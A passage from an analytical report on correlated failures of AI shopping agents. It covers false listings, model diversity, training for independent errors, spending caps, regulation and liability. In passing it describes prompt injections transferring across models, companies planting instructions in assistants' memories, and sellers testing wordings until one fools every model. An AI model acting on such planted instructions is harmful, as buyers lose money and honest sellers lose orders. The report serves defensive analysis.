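The sudden jump from no crash to certain crash is less likely in a shop. If a false page fools 10% of agents, doubling the number of agents doubles the number of leaky gloves sold, as long as the seller has stock. A jump could still occur where capacity is limited. For example, an honest glove maker might survive losing 30% of its orders in a month but go bankrupt if it loses 60%. Its survival would depend on how many buyers use models fooled by the page.

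Shopping mistakes may also last longer. The simulated stock recovered within minutes because traders who knew its value could profit by buying it cheaply. Nobody profits as quickly from correcting a false claim about gloves. A competitor might win some customers by exposing the claim, but would first have to convince the review site or the platform.

For the same reason, differences in timing protect shoppers less than traders. Other traders had time to absorb the same sales when they were spread over a longer period. Spreading purchases over a month gives a warehouse time to restock, but fewer people end up with leaky gloves only if somebody corrects the page in the meantime. Timing matters more for concert tickets or a one-day sale, when agents buy at the same time anyway.

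Buying agents may still follow the crowd, even though Hansen and Lee's traders overlooked a list of other people's trades. The models in the ACES shopping experiments favoured products with more reviews, perhaps because LLMs pay more attention to popularity when it appears as a familiar sign of quality. The swapped colours suggest a more direct risk, since an agent might misread a test report in which 1 is the best grade, and other agents could easily misread it in the same way.

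The double auction is relevant mainly to purchases that agents negotiate, such as a company's order for circuit boards, since most shops set fixed prices. It may be a poor guide even to those purchases. In the Magentic Marketplace simulation, buyers' agents usually accepted the first offer they received, while Struski and colleagues' agents held out for one more cent. The two studies used different models, but they also set different tasks. The auction agents were told to maximise profit and could see every bid, whereas the marketplace agents had to find a business that met a customer's needs. If a change of task can make agents bargain harder, how a model trades is weak evidence of which mistakes it will make when it shops.

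## Whether variety, outside limits or regulation would reduce the risk

Weakening one common factor does not protect buyers against the others. Spreading buyers over several models gives little protection against a false page that misleads every model, and correcting that page would not stop a trick that exploits one model. Spending caps and delays leave all the common factors in place, but they limit how much buyers lose before somebody notices the problem.

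### Moving half the buyers to a second model

Suppose that everyone uses model A, and that each week there is a 1% chance that a trick fools it and all its users buy the wrong gloves. Half the buyers then move to model B. Its failures are independent of A's, but it isn't as good, and the weekly chance that a trick fools it is 3%. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Average share of buyers fooled | Chance that at least half are fooled | Chance that all are fooled |
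|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on A | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Half on A, half on B | 2% | 4.0% | 0.03% |

Both models fail in 1% × 3% = 0.03% of weeks. Neither fails in 99% × 97% = 96.03% of weeks, so at least one fails in the other 3.97%. The move makes a total failure about 33 times rarer, but it doubles the average loss and makes a large failure about four times as common. The standard deviation falls only from 9.95 to 9.87 percentage points.

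The split is worthwhile only if a total failure does more than about four times as much harm as a half failure. If the only harm is $80 per buyer for useless gloves, a total failure is exactly twice as bad, and everyone should stay on A. A total failure could be more than four times as bad if honest glove makers can survive losing half their orders for a month but not all of them. Variety is much easier to justify when the second model is as good as the first. If B's risk were also 1%, the average loss would stay at 1%, and the split would be worthwhile whenever a total failure was more than twice as bad as a half failure.

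Real models aren't independent. In the security competition described earlier, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. The next table uses those rates as the chance that a trick that fools A also fools B:

| Chance that B fails when A does | At least half fooled | All fooled | The split pays off if a total failure is worse than a half failure by a factor of |
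|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (independent) | 4.0% | 0.03% | 4.1 |
| 44% | 3.6% | 0.44% | 5.6 |
| 81% | 3.2% | 0.81% | 12.5 |
| 100% | 3.0% | 1% | Never |

The average loss is 2% in every row. In the last row, buyers accept a worse model and get no benefit in return. A false page that misleads every model puts the market close to that row, whichever models buyers use. Ross and colleagues' doubts about mixing providers are consistent with this, though they are based on only seven models.

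#### Why buyers stay with the best model

A buyer faces a 1% risk with A and a 3% risk with B. On an $80 purchase, choosing B costs an extra $1.60 on average. The buyer gets no protection in return, because the benefit of fewer total failures goes to honest sellers and to whoever handles the refunds. So unless somebody offers a discount or imposes a rule, everyone chooses A.

Attackers prefer popular targets, which might drive some buyers away from A. But buyers have a reason to leave only once A is as risky as B, and by then everyone faces a 3% risk.

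Buyers have a better reason to use both models for the same purchase. If the agent buys only when A and B both approve, a trick has to fool both. Each buyer's risk then falls from 1% to 0.03% if the models are independent, and to between 0.44% and 0.81% at the transfer rates above. Failures are rarer, but all the buyers still fail together, so their correlation is as high as with A alone. Buyers also have to pay for a second model, wait longer and lose some good purchases when one model objects for no good reason.

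### Training models that fail on different things

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers how to train accurate yes-or-no predictors for several companies when only one dataset is available. The aim is to make it very unlikely that all the predictors get the same case wrong. A predictor might decide whether to approve a loan or, in shopping, whether a listing is honest.

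A model can get a particular case wrong because its dataset contains nothing like that case, or because the random choices made during training happened to turn out badly. A number called a seed determines those choices.

Retraining doesn't help if the data lacks the relevant examples. Suppose one listing in 1,000 carries a certain kind of fake certificate. A dataset of 1,000 listings has a 37% chance of including none of them, in which case no model trained on it has any evidence about such certificates. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 listings, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method avoids the need for more data. Reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ requires the amount of data to grow by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

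If chance is to blame, retraining on the same data with new seeds can help. The proof requires a property called pointwise replicability. Keep the seed fixed, replace the dataset with a fresh one from the same source, and the model's answer on a given case must change with a probability of at most *r*. It seems odd that consistency should produce variety, but the argument is short:

- Let *q* be the chance that one training run gets the case wrong, and suppose it is below one half. A seed that is wrong on at least half of all datasets uses up a lot of that *q*, so at most a fraction 2*q* of seeds can be like this.
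- On most datasets, few seeds depart from their usual answer. The fraction that do is at most √*r*, except on a fraction √*r* of unlucky datasets.
- On any other dataset, a run with a fresh seed is therefore wrong with a probability of at most 2*q* + √*r*, and *k* runs are all wrong with a probability of at most (2*q* + √*r*)^*k*.

With five models, a *q* of 5% and an *r* of 0.01%, the chance that all five are wrong is at most 0.0016% for at least 99% of datasets.

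This method needs too much data to be practical for most purposes. The amount grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/*r*², so an *r* of 0.01% requires tens of millions of times as much data, leaving aside a constant factor. Cohen and colleagues accept that it is usually far cheaper to train each model on a separate dataset, which takes five times the data for five models. When there is no money for more data, they suggest dividing the existing data among the models. Under some conditions, two models each trained on half the data can have a better guarantee against joint errors than one model trained on all of it, though each is less accurate by itself.

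For shopping, the theorems imply that vendors get more protection from separate data than from more copies of a model. But they apply only to yes-or-no predictions. Cohen and colleagues leave ranking, text generation and models that share pretrained parts to future research, and most buying agents involve all three.

The guarantees also hold only for a case chosen without regard to how the training turned out, but a dishonest seller can try hundreds of wordings on the finished models and keep one that works on all of them. Cohen and colleagues count a failure only when every model is wrong. That suits a loan applicant, who needs approval from only one bank, but a buyer whose agent runs on model A gains nothing from model B being right.

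### Limits outside the model

In Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market, limits enforced outside the LLM contained most of the damage from a fake headline, even though every agent still treated it as true. Similar limits could apply to purchases. NatWest's *Agentic payments* describes agents that act within preset permissions and boundaries, and under Walmart's scheme, customers set a spending limit for each agent.

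| Limit | What it stops | What gets through | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Large thefts and runaway orders | Bad products at ordinary prices | Raising the cap for big purchases |
| Delay before an order becomes final | Tricks that somebody discovers quickly | Slow biases and undiscovered tricks | Later delivery, missed tickets and sales |
| Human approval | Products or sellers that look wrong | False claims repeated in the agent's summary | Time and attention |
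| Seller verification | Fake shops and copied websites | False claims by real companies | Fewer new and small sellers |
| Cross-checking of sources | A single false page | A false claim that many pages copy | Slower searches, fewer new products |

#### Caps and delays

A spending cap on each agent limits each buyer's loss but does little to limit the total. A million agents capped at $100 each can still spend $80 million on leaky gloves at $80 a pair. A cap on the seller would work better against fake shops. If a payment service let a new shop take only $50,000 a day from agents until customers confirmed their deliveries, a fake shop could sell at most 625 pairs a day, however many agents it fooled. The fraudster could open more shops, but would need 1,600 of them to take $80 million in a day. Honest new shops that suddenly became popular would also have to turn customers away.

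A payment service could also pause agents' purchases of any product whose sales jump far above normal, much as stock exchanges pause trading when prices move sharply. That would catch some mass failures early, but it would also interrupt sales of genuinely popular products, and a competitor might trigger a pause with fake orders.

A delay before purchases become final protects more buyers if somebody discovers the problem quickly. Suppose a trick spoils the same number of purchases every day and every order can be cancelled for 24 hours. If the vendor discovers the trick after three days, a third of the affected buyers can still cancel. If discovery takes 114 days, the time Perplexity took to repair its browser, fewer than 1% can. A buyer who needs gloves by Friday may also not want to wait an extra day.

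#### Human approval

A person who sees the basket before approving a purchase can easily spot an unfamiliar shop or an unwanted blazer. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may eventually start to do so without checking them. Approval also uses up much of the time that delegation saves. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in the speech *Agents of change* that people might ask agents to do things like refill a fridge or refresh a wardrobe, and considers it unrealistic to rely on a human to check every action.

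Asking buyers only about unusual purchases would take less of their attention. The agent could buy the usual printer paper without asking, but check with the buyer about a new seller, a high price or a sudden change of brand. Checking brand changes would be especially useful against correlated mistakes, because a trick or a model update that moves a million buyers to a new brand would trigger a million questions. Many people would still say yes, but complaints might alert the vendor within hours. Something other than the model has to decide what counts as unusual, since a fooled model may not flag the purchase.

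#### Checking sellers and sources

Seller verification addresses the fake shops that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all recommended. Before paying, the agent or payment service could check that the company receiving the money is the brand's owner or an authorised dealer. This check wouldn't have stopped the 31 real companies that Microsoft caught planting instructions in assistants' memories, because they would all have passed it.

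Cross-checking helps only to the extent that the sources are independent. Suppose 5% of review pages make a false claim about whether gloves are waterproof. If the agent requires two independent pages to agree, the risk of accepting the false claim falls to 0.25%. If the second page copies the first half the time, the risk is about 2.6%. Reading more pages also gives attackers more chances. If one page in 1,000 contains a working prompt injection, an agent that reads ten pages instead of one raises its risk of encountering an injection from 0.1% to about 1%. The part of the system that reads the extra pages should therefore be unable to buy anything.

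These checks can also become a shared weakness. If most agents consult one register of trusted sellers, a fraudster who gets onto it passes the check for all of them. But the register's operator can audit and correct its entries, which is easier than finding every wording that fools a model.

### Official warnings and binding rules

Nagaraj and Lee argued that individual firms underinvest in protection against shared failures, which is a reason for regulators to require a minimum level of it. Officials have discussed the danger of similar AI systems, but mostly in finance and mostly in nonbinding warnings.

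The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by the board's advisory scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) warn that a flaw in a widely used model, or a corrupt update to shared data, could make many institutions fail at once. Traditional stress tests, which use data on what banks owe each other, don't capture this risk well.

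Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools are probably sufficient once regulators adjust them. They suggest changing capital and liquidity requirements, using circuit breakers more widely, labelling financial products that use AI, and making AI providers bear some of the losses. But they write that concentration and model uniformity may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework. This warning seems more relevant to shared models, because extra capital helps a bank survive a loss but doesn't make its model less like its competitors'.

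The committee's proposals aren't binding, and the authorities it advises have no power over AI providers, which aren't financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act, though binding, focuses on risks to individuals and so can't address most sources of systemic risk. They add that the EU's binding rules on the resilience of financial firms' critical technology suppliers cover only cloud computing and not the systemic risks those suppliers create.

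Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England was testing whether AI agents might herd and amplify selloffs. The Bank said its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets, where risks were likely to grow, potentially rapidly. In the June speech, Breeden warned that agents which respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify volatility, and raised the idea of market-wide kill switches. *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (Seers, Reuters) describes this as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were enough. The speech created no rule, and the next step Breeden mentioned on payments by AI agents was a consultation by the UK Treasury.

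US lawmakers have mainly asked questions. On June 23, 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about brokerages that let AI agents trade shares for customers (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risks to market integrity, and what legal responsibilities brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves have (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). The letter contained 13 questions and set a deadline of July 31. A blogger had found no public reply by August 13 (elmerdata.ai, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

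#### Warnings about shopping

The warning most directly about shopping came from six banks in September 2026: NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They said the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They worried that agents might type customers' card details straight into websites or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported that banks had detected AI agents in customers' accounts.

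The banks want sellers and payment firms to know when an agent is involved in a transaction, and agents' decisions to be more transparent. They also want customers to be free to choose their agent, and competing systems to work together. Banks issue the cards that newer payment methods might replace, so some of these proposals suit them commercially, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong. Customers who can switch easily can leave a bad agent, but a common technical standard would be one more thing all the agents share.

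None of these proposals, as The Express Tribune reports them, addresses many agents making the same mistake, but a disclosure rule could still help. If every payment recorded which agent and model had made it, a bank could see whether refund requests suddenly rose for one model or for all of them. That would help the bank distinguish a flaw in one model from a false source that misled several models.

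The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat consumers, has looked more at responsibility than at correlation. Reed and colleagues report that its Mills Review recognises that regulators may be unable to identify a responsible party when people delegate decisions to AI, though this is a finding rather than a rule. Consumer and competition law are better suited to shopping than financial regulation, because bank capital requirements don't address a retailer that steers its agents towards its own brand or a review site that publishes false claims.

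#### Who measures correlation

Central banks have started to study correlated decisions, though only among AI investors. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, built the simulation *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In it, LLM agents act as portfolio managers alongside simpler agents that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out how the LLMs interpret information and allocate money, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The project was still under way in June 2026.

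It could show which features of an agent's design lead to herding, some of which may matter for shopping, but not how often real buying agents fail together. Card networks, large retailers and payment services are better placed to measure that because they see purchases made by many companies' agents.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Whoever pays for mistakes has the strongest reason to prevent them, but nobody has settled who pays. At the June 2026 panel that Kahn covered, Courtney Robinson of the finance company Akoya said that liability was "wide open right now" and that companies were negotiating it with each other. There was no standard for purchases the customer never intended. Matt Maher expected large companies to use their terms and conditions to avoid liability, but thought customers would blame the shop anyway, just as Maher would complain to Gap if Maher's agent bought an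 unwanted blazer there.

Payment companies and retailers see the same gap. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* warns that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability no longer hold when agents act for people. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 finance and risk managers at British online retailers, calls liability unresolved and finds that few respondents feel they have the guidance they need. In the US, the Consumer Bankers Association sees possible gaps in how two laws, one on electronic transfers and one on lending, apply to purchases that an agent starts, but it doesn't call for immediate new regulation.

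GLEIF (2026), a foundation that promotes standard identity codes for organisations, disagrees that the law is the main obstacle. It argues that existing law can assign responsibility, but that companies need practical ways to prove what a customer authorised an agent to do. Such proof would settle many disputes over unauthorised purchases, such as a blazer the customer never asked for. It would help less when the customer authorised the purchase of waterproof gloves and the agent bought leaky ones because it believed a false listing.

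Reed and colleagues think the problem is deeper, because no single company understands the whole system. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while the company that builds a product on it knows how it will be used but may not know its weaknesses. They would leave the main responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the AI, but want the law to consider what each supplier knew and could have prevented. A model law from the United Nations commission on trade law takes a simpler approach. According to them, it holds the user of an automated system to a transaction unless the other side knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The model law is a template and has legal force only in countries that adopt it.

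That rule would treat two victims of the same mass failure differently. A buyer could probably get out of a purchase from the seller who planted the trick, but a buyer whose agent chose badly because of a bug in the model might have to pay an honest shop that had no reason to suspect anything. A shop that suddenly received 100,000 identical orders might have reason to be suspicious, so correlation could become evidence that the agents had malfunctioned.

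Making vendors liable for their models' mistakes would give them a stronger reason to repair flaws centrally, but it wouldn't encourage variety. Suppose each vendor had to refund $80 whenever a trick fooled its model. In the example with two models, A's vendor would have to add an average of $0.80 to the price of each purchase and B's vendor $2.40. Even more buyers would then choose A. The average loss would be low, but if a million buyers each made one purchase the week A failed, its vendor would owe $80 million. An insurer couldn't spread that risk by covering more of A's users.
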